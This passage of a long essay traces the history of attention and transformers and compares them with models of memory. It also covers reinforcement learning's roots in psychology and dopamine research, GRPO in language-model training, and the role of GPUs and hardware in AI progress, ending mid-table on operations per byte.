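Bahdanau's network still used recurrent networks to read and write, and attention only connected them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence. According to a footnote in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another.

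"Attention Is All You Need" criticized recurrent networks mainly because each step needs the result of the one before. A GPU can compensate by processing several sentences at once, but long sentences use so much memory that few fit. With attention, the model can train on all positions in a sentence at once, because the correct translation is already known and a mask hides the later words from each position. The trained model loses this advantage when it translates a new sentence, because it needs each word it produces to choose the next.

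Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by the amount of computation, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and the distance a signal travels between two positions. For a sentence of n tokens and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d². With 50 tokens and the paper's vector length of 512, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. With 5,000 tokens, attention would need about ten times as many as recurrence. The recurrent layer must take 50 steps in sequence for the 50-token sentence, while attention takes a constant number for a sentence of any length.

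The distance between words matters because gradients can shrink over many steps, a problem that has little to do with hardware. Attention avoids this problem by connecting any two words directly. So using hardware better was a leading motive for the transformer, but not the only one.

The choice of scoring method shows the influence of hardware most clearly. In theory, Bahdanau's small scoring network and the transformer's multiplication of queries by keys need similar amounts of computation. Vaswani and colleagues chose multiplication because highly optimized code for matrix products makes it much faster in practice and lets it use less memory. But when queries and keys have many dimensions, the products become so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and its slope almost vanishes. Dividing the products by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, corrects this. Vaswani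 and colleagues also found that keys with fewer dimensions made translations worse, and suggested that a more sophisticated way to compare tokens might help.

The designers had to fix other problems too. Averaging blurs information from different positions, so each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. Eight heads scored 0.9 BLEU points higher than one. Attention also doesn't account for word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

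Google's researchers trained the transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. The larger model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, was 28.4 for English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 for English to French (41.0 in one passage of the paper). Even the smaller model beat the best earlier system that combined several networks for English to German, with about a twenty-third of the training computation. Others had already recognised the problem of sequential steps, and several earlier designs had tried to avoid them by using convolution.

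Two of the transformer's inventors have since linked it to chips more explicitly. In a Google blog post of August 2017, Uszkoreit called the transformer a much better fit for modern machine learning hardware. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Noam Shazeer said that algorithms follow hardware, and that deep learning took off roughly because it can be built from matrix multiplications, which have high arithmetic intensity. The 2017 paper does not justify any design choice with a fact about the brain.

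### What psychologists mean by attention

Psychologists use "attention" to mean the way a person or animal deals with some things at the expense of others. In Michael Posner's experiments of around 1980, a cue showed people where a target would probably appear. They responded faster if it appeared there and more slowly if it appeared elsewhere. In the visual cortex, paying attention to an object usually strengthens the responses of the cells that represent it. Most theories of attention assume that the brain cannot process everything fully at once.

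A transformer processes everything. In every head, each token has its own weights over all the others, and a token with a weight near zero takes as much calculation as one with a weight near 1. The weights compete, since they add up to 1, but the competition does not reduce the amount of calculation. The operation is more like remembering than concentrating, because the query acts as a cue that retrieves whatever is stored under similar keys.

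Also in 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a network that was closer to what psychologists mean by attention. Inspired by human eye movements, they designed it to process an image through a series of small glimpses and skip the rest to save computation. Such networks remain far less common than transformers.

Hassabis and colleagues connect the two meanings of attention by pointing out that it can also turn inwards, to the contents of memory. They write that this idea from neuroscience inspired work in AI, and list Bahdanau's translation results among its successes. This account may be true of Graves's work, but it does not fit what Bahdanau says.

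### Equivalences with models of memory

Researchers have since shown that attention closely resembles several models of memory, some of them much older than the transformer.

| Model | First published | Match with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weights | 1981, in learned form 1991 | Exact if softmax is left out |
| Hopfield network | 1982, new version 2020 | Exact for one step of the new version |
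| Sparse distributed memory | 1988 | Approximate |
| Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine | 2020 | Close, after simplification and without softmax |
| Neurons with astrocytes | 2023 | Approximate, by design |

**Fast weights.** Unlike ordinary weights, fast weights keep changing with the input after training ends, so they can hold a temporary memory. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed them in 1981 in a theory of how the brain works, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that learns to set the fast weights of another network.

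*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) states the link most clearly, and the three tokens above can illustrate it. Without softmax or the division by √d, the output for "chase" is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). A network can also compute this output by storing the keys and values in a small matrix before applying the query. For each token, it multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the results to the matrix, which is a form of Hebb's rule. After three tokens the matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the query (1, 0) gives (3, 1) again.

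The two results agree for any numbers only because the order of the multiplications makes no difference. The exponential in softmax acts on the score of a query and a key together, so one cannot add everything up before knowing the query. The proof therefore covers "linear" transformers, which replace the exponential with a function that is easier to separate, and does not address how they normalize the weights.

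Part of the connection between attention and fast weights was known before the transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, with showing in 2016 that attention without normalization is equivalent to fast weights. Ba's group started from the fact that real synapses change on many timescales and recommended fast weights as a neurally plausible way of attending to the recent past. Vaswani and colleagues cite Ba's paper on layer normalization but not the one on fast weights.

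**Hopfield networks.** The physicist John Hopfield's network of 1982 stores patterns and restores a complete one from a damaged copy. If small errors are acceptable, it can hold about 0.14 patterns per unit. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built a version whose units take continuous values, so that it could serve as a layer in a deep network. Its update rule is

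new state = X·softmax(β·Xᵀ·state)

where the columns of X are the stored patterns and β controls how sharply the network prefers the closest one. With β = 1/√d and learned weights for queries, keys and values, this is the transformer's attention. Ramsauer and colleagues called the match surprising.

The formulas agree without any special assumptions about the data, but the guarantees that make the network a good memory do need some. The number of patterns it can hold grows exponentially with d if they are random and of equal length, and one update is enough to retrieve a pattern that differs clearly from the rest. The keys in a language model may not meet these conditions. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) points out that attention over a growing text sums only over positions that have already appeared. More importantly for the history, the network that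 matches attention exactly came three years after the transformer.

Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model, sparse distributed memory, gives each neuron a fixed address, which is a long string of zeros and ones. To store a memory, the model writes it to all neurons whose addresses are close to the memory's own. To recall something, it reads from all neurons whose addresses are close to the cue and takes a majority vote. Memories more similar to the cue share more neurons with it, so they count for more in the vote.

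Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that this overlap falls almost exponentially as the distance between memory and cue grows, at least for the closest memories. Softmax weights fall in the same way. The approximation requires queries and keys of length 1 and a suitable value of β. In translation models that already normalized their queries and keys, the trained values of β were between 10 and 25, which lies between the best values for different purposes, such as coping with noisy cues. Those best values assume random memories, and Bricken and Pehlevan could only infer β indirectly for OpenAI's GPT-2.

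Kanerva respected some biological constraints but worked independently of anatomy, and his model turned out to closely fit the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Attention is therefore linked to the brain by two comparisons, one between attention and Kanerva's model and the other between that model and the cerebellum, both made after the fact. Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge gaps in the second comparison, such as its failure to explain how the cerebellum can store time intervals.

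Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) write in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* that the transformer was "developed without the brain in mind". They compared it with their Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of how the hippocampus and nearby cortex learn about space. The task is to predict what comes next on a walk. Someone who sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and finally west should expect the cat again, even if they have never made that last move before.

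The researchers changed the transformer in three ways. Queries and keys contain only positions, while values contain only what was seen there. The network uses only past inputs. It también calculates each position recurrently, from the previous position and the last move. After training, some of the position signals resembled grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. The mathematical comparison covers a single step of memory retrieval and leaves out the model's activation function and the transformer's softmax. It also assumes that some extra weights are constant.

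Whittington and colleagues claim a close relationship only with models of the hippocampus, not with the brain itself. Their third change restores some of the recurrence that Google had removed. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a looser comparison, which it describes as functional rather than anatomical. It says that both systems link separate items and retrieve them from partial cues.

Softmax would be awkward to compute with neurons, because each weight depends on a total over all the tokens. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) suggest that astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells, could supply the total. A single human astrocyte can touch up to two million synapses. In the proposed circuit, synapses store keys and values by Hebb's rule while connections to the astrocyte add up the keys. When a query arrives, the astrocyte weakens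 all the synapses in proportion to the total, which amounts to the division in softmax.

The proof shows that such a circuit can approximate attention if its neurons respond in the particular way needed to imitate the exponential, the astrocyte averages its calcium signal over its whole territory, and another signal switches the circuit between storing and reading. Kozachkov and colleagues present the circuit as a hypothesis and also describe one that approximates attention without astrocytes.

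### Convergence on a short-term memory

The brain account is strongest here as a claim of convergence. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell calls attention the functional equivalent of fast synaptic weights. He argues that a lack of short-term memory severely limited recurrent networks. To keep a GPU busy, they had to process many unrelated sequences in parallel, and each sequence needed its own temporary memory, which took up scarce space. The transformer instead fills the GPU with successive moments of one sequence, so their activity forms a single large memory that every later moment can use. He thinks this memory turned out to matter more than recurrence.

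Any system that has to use something it encountered a minute ago needs a memory it can write to immediately, as well as the slow learning that builds skills. By 1988, memory theorists had proposed fast weights, Hopfield networks and sparse distributed memory, all of which retrieve by comparing a cue with what is stored. Google's engineers arrived at nearly the same operation while trying to speed up translation. This looks like the evidence Byrnes asked for, an AI invention that turns out to have evolved first.

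The equivalence between attention and a model of memory was found in 2020, so it cannot have caused the invention of attention in 2014 or the transformer in 2017. Some models of memory are older, but the records of the invention give no sign that anyone used them. Engineers could still have converged on an operation that the brain uses, but nobody has shown that the brain uses it. The proofs connect attention only with models of memory, and these models place the operation variously in synapses in general, the cerebellum, the hippocampus and astrocytes. The brain may use the same operation in all of them. Or a similarity-weighted average, which statisticians found without any theory of memory, may be so simple that it can be found in almost any such theory.

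The transformer also stores information differently from a synapse. It keeps every token's key and value unchanged, so its memory grows with the text. A matrix of fast weights stays the same size, and the associations stored in it begin to interfere once they outnumber the entries in a key. Schlag and colleagues reduced this interference with Widrow and Hoff's error-correcting rule, which replaces an old association instead of adding to it. Some language models released since 2025, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, use a descendant of that method in most of their layers, mainly to save memory and computation on long texts.

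## Reinforcement learning: ideas passing between psychology, neuroscience and AI

Most of the networks described so far learn from examples that come with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives only a number, the reward, which may arrive long after the action that led to it. For example, a chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20. DeepMind used reinforcement learning for its game-playing programs, and developers of language models now use it to improve the models' reasoning.

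### Learning from surprise

The idea of learning from rewards is much older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated the "law of effect", which holds that animals become more likely to repeat an action if something satisfying follows it. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that this law could not fully explain learning. He taught rats that a noise signalled an electric shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, even though a shock followed it every time.

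Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them:

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly one signal predicts the outcome, ΣV is the combined prediction of all the signals present, λ is the outcome itself, and α sets the speed of learning. If the noise already predicts the shock perfectly, ΣV and λ are both 1. The error is then zero, so the light gains no predictive strength.

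Apart from the notation, this is the rule that Widrow and Hoff derived in 1960 for their machine with seventeen knobs. Rich Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, and his doctoral supervisor Andrew Barto pointed out the match in 1981. Engineers had the rule twelve years before psychologists, and neither group found it by studying the brain.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain how learning spreads through a sequence. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell can then learn to salivate at a light that comes before the bell, even if no food follows the light and bell while it learns this. Hassabis and colleagues single out this effect, second-order conditioning, as particularly relevant to the method Sutton and Barto later developed.

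That method is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in full in 1988. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from each situation s. After every step, it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

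Suppose V(s) is 0.5, the step brings no reward, V(s′) is 1 and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of V(s) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54. The estimate rises without any reward because the program has reached a situation with a high estimated value, as the dog does when the bell follows the light. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the reward to the situations that lead up to it.

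### The other root, in control theory

Temporal-difference learning also comes partly from engineering. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming to find the best sequence of decisions for controlling a system. His methods used an equation in which the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The error δ measures how far the current estimates are from satisfying this equation. But Bellman's methods required complete knowledge of the system in advance, so they did not look like learning.

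Arthur Samuel of IBM came close to temporal-difference learning in 1959 without drawing on research into animal learning. His draughts program adjusted its rating of a position towards the ratings it gave to positions a few moves later.

In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins, who invented the most widely used variant of reinforcement learning, describes how the two roots came together for him. At a machine learning conference in 1987, he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including one from 1983 about a program that learned to balance a pole. The algorithm fascinated Watkins, but he could see no theory behind it. He found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming in his company's library. He then asked how a small animal could find the best behaviour if it lived inside one of Bellman's dynamic programming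 problems and did not know the rules.

His answer, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation, and uses the best action available in the next situation to calculate the error:

δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Watkins took his question from animal behaviour and his mathematics from control theory. Sutton and Barto seem to have done the same. They were already modelling conditioning in 1981, and most of the experiments they later explained with temporal-difference learning were available by then. By Gershman's stricter test, the data were not what they lacked. Still, they got more than vague encouragement from second-order conditioning, which showed them something a good learning rule should be able to do.

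### Dopamine

In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's group in Switzerland recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. These cells release dopamine across large parts of the brain. Their response depended on whether the monkeys expected the juice, which would not be true of a simple pleasure signal. They fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the cells fired a burst at the cue and responded little to the juice itself. If the juice then failed to appear, the cells fell silent when it was due.

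Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the pattern as a temporal-difference error. They published a detailed model in 1996, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague presented the theory in *Science* a year later. Dayan knew the algorithms well, having worked with Watkins on the proof that Q-learning finds the right values. With a reward of 1 and γ set to 1 for simplicity, the errors after training are easy to compare with the recordings:

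| Event | r + V(s′) − V(s) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without a signal | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Signal that predicts juice | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice after the signal | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | Little change |
| No juice after the signal | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Pause |

Later experiments tested whether these bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's design with rats and sugar water, but used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats now learned about the added signal, as expected if the burst acts as an error signal. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the theory, reporting that dopamine release in mice better fitted a model in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely causes.

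Sutton and Barto designed their rule partly to reproduce the behaviour of animals, so some match with animal brains is less surprising than it would be for an algorithm from control theory alone. Dopamine is therefore weak evidence that engineers and evolution reached the same solution independently. But AI did inform neuroscience, because the dopamine recordings made much more sense once the algorithm was available.

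Distributional reinforcement learning is a clearer case. Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates only the average future reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind trained a network to estimate the range of possible future rewards and their probabilities, which raised its scores on Atari video games. They argued for the method using mathematics and its results.

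One way to learn such a range is to have different units weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A unit that responds equally to good and bad surprises settles at 5. A unit that takes steps three times as large for good surprises as for bad ones of the same size settles at 7.5, where the upward and downward steps balance on average (3 × 2.5 = 7.5). A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the units' estimates show how much the reward varies.

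Dabney and colleagues, working with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, looked for this pattern in existing recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that had received rewards of seven different sizes. They published the results in *Nature* in 2020. Some neurons responded to a medium-sized reward as better than expected while others responded to the same reward as worse, and the more optimistic cells responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones. The researchers could roughly reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. The recordings were several years old, but nobody had analysed them in this way until researchers got the idea from the algorithm. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues in Uchida's laboratory reported further support from the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

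### Who invented experience replay?

DeepMind's first widely known program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It combined Q-learning with a convolutional network and experience replay. At each step, the program stored the screen, its action, the reward and the next screen. As it continued to play, it trained on random samples of these records.

Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact "directly inspired" experience replay. According to one such theory, which Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland review, the hippocampus learns individual experiences quickly and the neocortex gradually builds structured knowledge. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences so that the neocortex can learn from them. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told Research & Development World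 that this theory inspired components of the game-playing network.

The first DQN paper gives a different impression. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit replay to a 1993 report by the roboticist Long-Ji Lin and cite no neuroscience. Their program kept the last million frames and trained on 32 stored experiences at a time. They had three reasons for this:

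- The program can learn from each experience more than once.
- Successive frames are very similar, and mixing them with older ones makes training less erratic.
- A program that currently prefers to move left sees mostly the left side of the screen, which can trap it in a bad habit.

A longer version, published in *Nature* in 2015, called replay "biologically inspired" and cited research on the hippocampus as well as Lin. Kumaran and Demis Hassabis, who had both studied the hippocampus, co-wrote this version but not the earlier one, so the biological explanation may have been added afterwards. However, Hassabis was already running DeepMind in 2013 and could have steered his engineers towards replay without being named on the paper.

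Lin had introduced the method at Carnegie Mellon University in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991). His fuller account, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), describes a simulated creature that had to find food while avoiding obstacles and enemies. Lin thought it wasteful to learn from an experience once and throw it away, especially if it was rare or had involved damage. He compared replay with learning a model of the world and practising inside it. Replay worked better because a useful model took time to learn.

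Lin's references cover machine learning, dynamic programming and neural networks, but not the hippocampus. The closest to neuroscience is a chapter by Barto, Sutton and Watkins in *Learning and Computational Neuroscience*, which he uses for its learning methods. There may be a weaker link through psychology, because Lin discusses Sutton's Dyna program, which learns from simulated experiences, and Hassabis and colleagues trace Dyna to psychological theories of mental models.

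The dates do not settle the matter, since David Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and passes them to the neocortex. The best-known early evidence of replay in sleeping rats came in 1994, and the theory DeepMind cites followed in 1995. That theory also draws on AI, because James McClelland and colleagues proposed it partly to explain how brains avoid a known fault of artificial networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one.

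Lin replayed experiences in reverse order, a detail that does look like convergence. If food lies ten steps away, simple temporal-difference learning passes its value back by one step each time the program replays the path forwards, so the first step benefits only after ten replays. A single backward replay carries the value all the way to the first step. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson found that a rat's hippocampus replays a path in reverse when the rat pauses after running it. DQN, by contrast, replayed experiences drawn at random.

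A later improvement to DQN has also been linked to both neuroscience and earlier AI research. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues made DQN replay some experiences more often than others. Hassabis and colleagues compare this with replay in the hippocampus, which seems to favour rewarding events, but Schaul's method favours events with large prediction errors, whether good or bad. Mnih and colleagues had suggested a similar change in 2013, by analogy with a planning algorithm from twenty years earlier.

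### Does psychology count as neuroscience?

Who gets the credit for most of these methods depends on whether psychology counts as part of neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues count it, so they call neuroscience instrumental in the rise of reinforcement learning. Two weeks after their review appeared, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), three of the review's four authors, gave a more specific account in *AI and Neuroscience*, on DeepMind's website. They write that the original idea came from psychological theories of animal learning, that machine learning researchers developed it, and that those researchers' work then helped to explain dopamine neurons. Chance, Aimone and colleagues, in *Crossing the Cleft*, similarly place reinforcement learning closer to psychology and cognitive neuroscience than to research on neural mechanisms.

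The wide definition is defensible, because behaviour is evidence about the algorithm that produces it. Rescorla and Wagner inferred a hidden quantity, the prediction error, from animals' behaviour, and physiologists later found something very like it in the brain. But behaviour is rather weak evidence, since many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Samuel and Bellman also reached much of the same mathematics without studying animals.

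The narrow definition fits better if the claim is that engineers learned how the brain works and rebuilt it. Sutton and Barto had no recordings of dopamine neurons to copy. Psychology inspired temporal-difference learning, one of the better-documented cases of inspiration in the history of AI, but findings about neural tissue contributed very little.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning became part of training language models before it was used to make them reason. OpenAI used a 2017 method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the models behind ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers, a separate network learned to predict their preferences, and its score served as the reward. PPO also trains a value network, a later form of V(s), to estimate the reward to expect at each point in an answer. The language model then becomes more likely to produce words that led to a better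 result than the value network estimated.

The value network is often about as large as the language model itself, so it takes up a great deal of memory. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method that does without it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

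advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every word in the correct answer and lowers it for the words in the others, without identifying which step of the argument was the good one.

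DeepSeek cited savings in memory and computation as a main reason for the change, and noted that a value network is hard to train when the reward comes only at the end of an answer. In January 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a demanding American school mathematics contest. Many developers of open models adopted GRPO or variants of it, and DeepSeek still used a modified version for V3.2 in December 2025. The companies with the strongest closed models publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how many of them use GRPO or a variant in 2026.

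GRPO retains Thorndike's law of effect, since the model repeats what earned a reward. It also compares each reward with an expectation, much as Rescorla and Wagner proposed. But this expectation is just an average over a few attempts, and statisticians subtract it for a separate reason, to make the estimated slopes less noisy. The method descends more directly from REINFORCE, an algorithm derived mathematically in 1992 by Ronald Williams, who also helped make backpropagation famous. DeepSeek removed V(s) to save memory, so GRPO does not pass value back from one moment to the one before. That step is the part of reinforcement learning that best matches the dopamine recordings.

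Researchers have not settled whether language models learn better without a value network. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also left it out when training Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, arguing that a model should be free to explore a wrong path as long as it eventually recovers. Three months later, ByteDance researchers put a value network back, and their mid-sized model solved 60% of the problems in the same contest, compared with 50% using their earlier method without one. They had also made other changes, and they had to train the value network separately first to keep it from misleading the language model.

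## Evidence from hardware: when methods succeeded and what shaped them

DeepSeek left out the value network partly to save memory, and Google left out recurrence partly to make fuller use of its chips. Beyond these choices about single components, hardware could explain why neural networks achieved fairly little for decades and then overtook other methods within a few years.

### The move to GPUs

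Until the mid-2000s, ordinary processors (CPUs) became faster mainly because chipmakers kept raising their clock speed, which helped every program. After heat ended these increases, makers of graphics chips could still use extra transistors to add arithmetic units, but this helps only programs that do many similar calculations at once.

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) explains that before 2007, programmers could use GPUs for non-graphics work only by translating their calculations into graphics operations. A few groups did this for neural networks starting in 2005, with modest gains. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

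In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a graphics card to train the kind of network that Hinton's group had introduced for pre-training. The card, a GTX 280 sold to gamers, ran the training 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU. Their largest test network, with 45 million weights, took 29 minutes to process a million examples on the card and more than a day on the CPU. Comparable published networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

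They had to organise the work around the chip's memory. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took only 0.5% and copying the numbers to and from the card took the rest. So they kept all the weights on the card and sent the training examples over in large blocks. They also tried networks in which each group of hidden units takes input from one patch of the image and has its own weights, rather like cells in the visual cortex. With these networks, the speed-up fell to about tenfold, because the work consisted of many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

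Cireşan and colleagues wanted to know whether deep networks trained by plain backpropagation failed or only needed more time. They used no convolution, pre-training or rectifiers. On a GTX 280, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a CPU, their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misclassified 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits after 114.5 hours of training. The same training would have taken about six months on a CPU. The result was only slightly better than those of the best earlier methods, which were more complicated and misclassified 39 and 40 digits. Distorting the training images slightly in each round, so that the same image rarely appeared twice, also contributed. Still, Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their network with nine hidden layers of tanh units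 misclassified only 44 digits, so rectifiers made deep training easier but were not always necessary.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Their entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest averaged the predictions of several such networks. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

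Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. Each therefore held half the network, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, the first layer on one card learned mostly edges without colour, and the first layer on the other learned mostly patches of colour. Neuroscientists have described partly separate processing of form and colour in the visual cortex, so someone who did not know about the cards might have thought the split was copied from the brain. Designers dropped the split once a network of this size fitted on one card.

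The result fits the hardware explanation of timing well. LeCun's best-known digit reader, from 1998, had the same basic design but only about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Fukushima had drawn on the visual cortex to design a network in 1980, so poor contact between neuroscience and network design cannot explain most of the delay. But large collections of labelled photographs were also new, as were dropout and the routine use of rectifiers. Krizhevsky and his colleagues said that the size of their network was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results from faster GPUs and larger datasets.

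Google researchers took a different approach the same year, training a network on unlabeled frames from YouTube videos (*Building high level features*). The frames were 200 × 200 pixels, instead of the 32 × 32 then common in such research. The network had over a billion weights, and training it took several days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. With 16 machines, they trained one with 11 billion weights.

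Like Google's, their network followed the cortex more closely than a convolutional network does, because every unit had its own weights. At first it ran at less than a third of the GPUs' top speed. They then changed its structure slightly, for speed rather than for any biological reason, by giving whole blocks of units exactly the same window on the image. Each block could then be computed as an ordinary matrix product, and the main calculations ran at 65–80% of the speed of standard matrix multiplication.

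Google's cluster had far more hardware than Krizhevsky and colleagues used, yet most later work on images followed the latter's approach of training convolutional networks on labelled data. Researchers with plenty of computing power still have to work out which network to build.

### Moravec's forecast

If hardware determines how fast AI advances, one should be able to forecast AI from the price of computation. Hans Moravec tried this repeatedly. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec estimated that the computers were about a million times too slow.

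He later based his figure on the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) writes that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should be equivalent to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His 1988 estimate, scaled by the number of neurons instead of volume, was a tenth of this. He used neuroscience to measure the brain's output without needing to know how the rest of the brain works.

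In 1988 he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach his lower figure by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach the higher figure by about 2030. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap enough machines in the 2020s. This part of the forecast was very accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money), performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

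Memory has not kept up. In a 1998 peer commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg put the brain's storage at about 10¹⁴ bytes, assuming one byte per synapse. The RTX 5090 has 32 billion bytes of memory, about 3,000 times less. Training, however, already uses more computation than Moravec's estimate implies for a human brain, which would perform about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. OpenAI used about three times that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 200 times the brain's total. Either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought or it learns much more from each operation.

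Moravec was also wrong about the method. In a reply to Sandberg, he wrote that approaches more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for robots, because robots had fast serial processors while the brain had to make do with huge numbers of slow components. The machines that fulfilled his forecast contain thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, and mostly run neural networks. He had reasons to distrust parallel machines. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about twice the speed of his desktop computer because the processors communicated too slowly.

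Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a more general objection. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, were problems that many AI researchers avoided because they considered them limited by computing power. They preferred problems limited by how much a program knew, and nothing showed that faster chips would help with those. The objection was reasonable in 1998, but language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge by training on text. This training requires enormous amounts of computation, as well as a digital collection of human writing, which faster chips don't provide.

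### Operations per byte

Moravec counted operations per second, but a chip reaches its top speed only if the numbers arrive in time. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, and each weight is a two-byte (16-bit) number. The weights occupy 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33.6 million bytes. For a single input vector, the chip uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it does 33.6 million operations, or one per byte of weights.

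For a batch of 512 vectors, it does 512 times as many operations with the same weights. The inputs and outputs add 4.2 million bytes each. Each second, Nvidia's B200, a widely used chip for training language models, can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ such operations and move 8 × 10¹² bytes, so its break-even point is about 280 operations per byte.

| | One vector | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 33.6 million | 17.2 billion |
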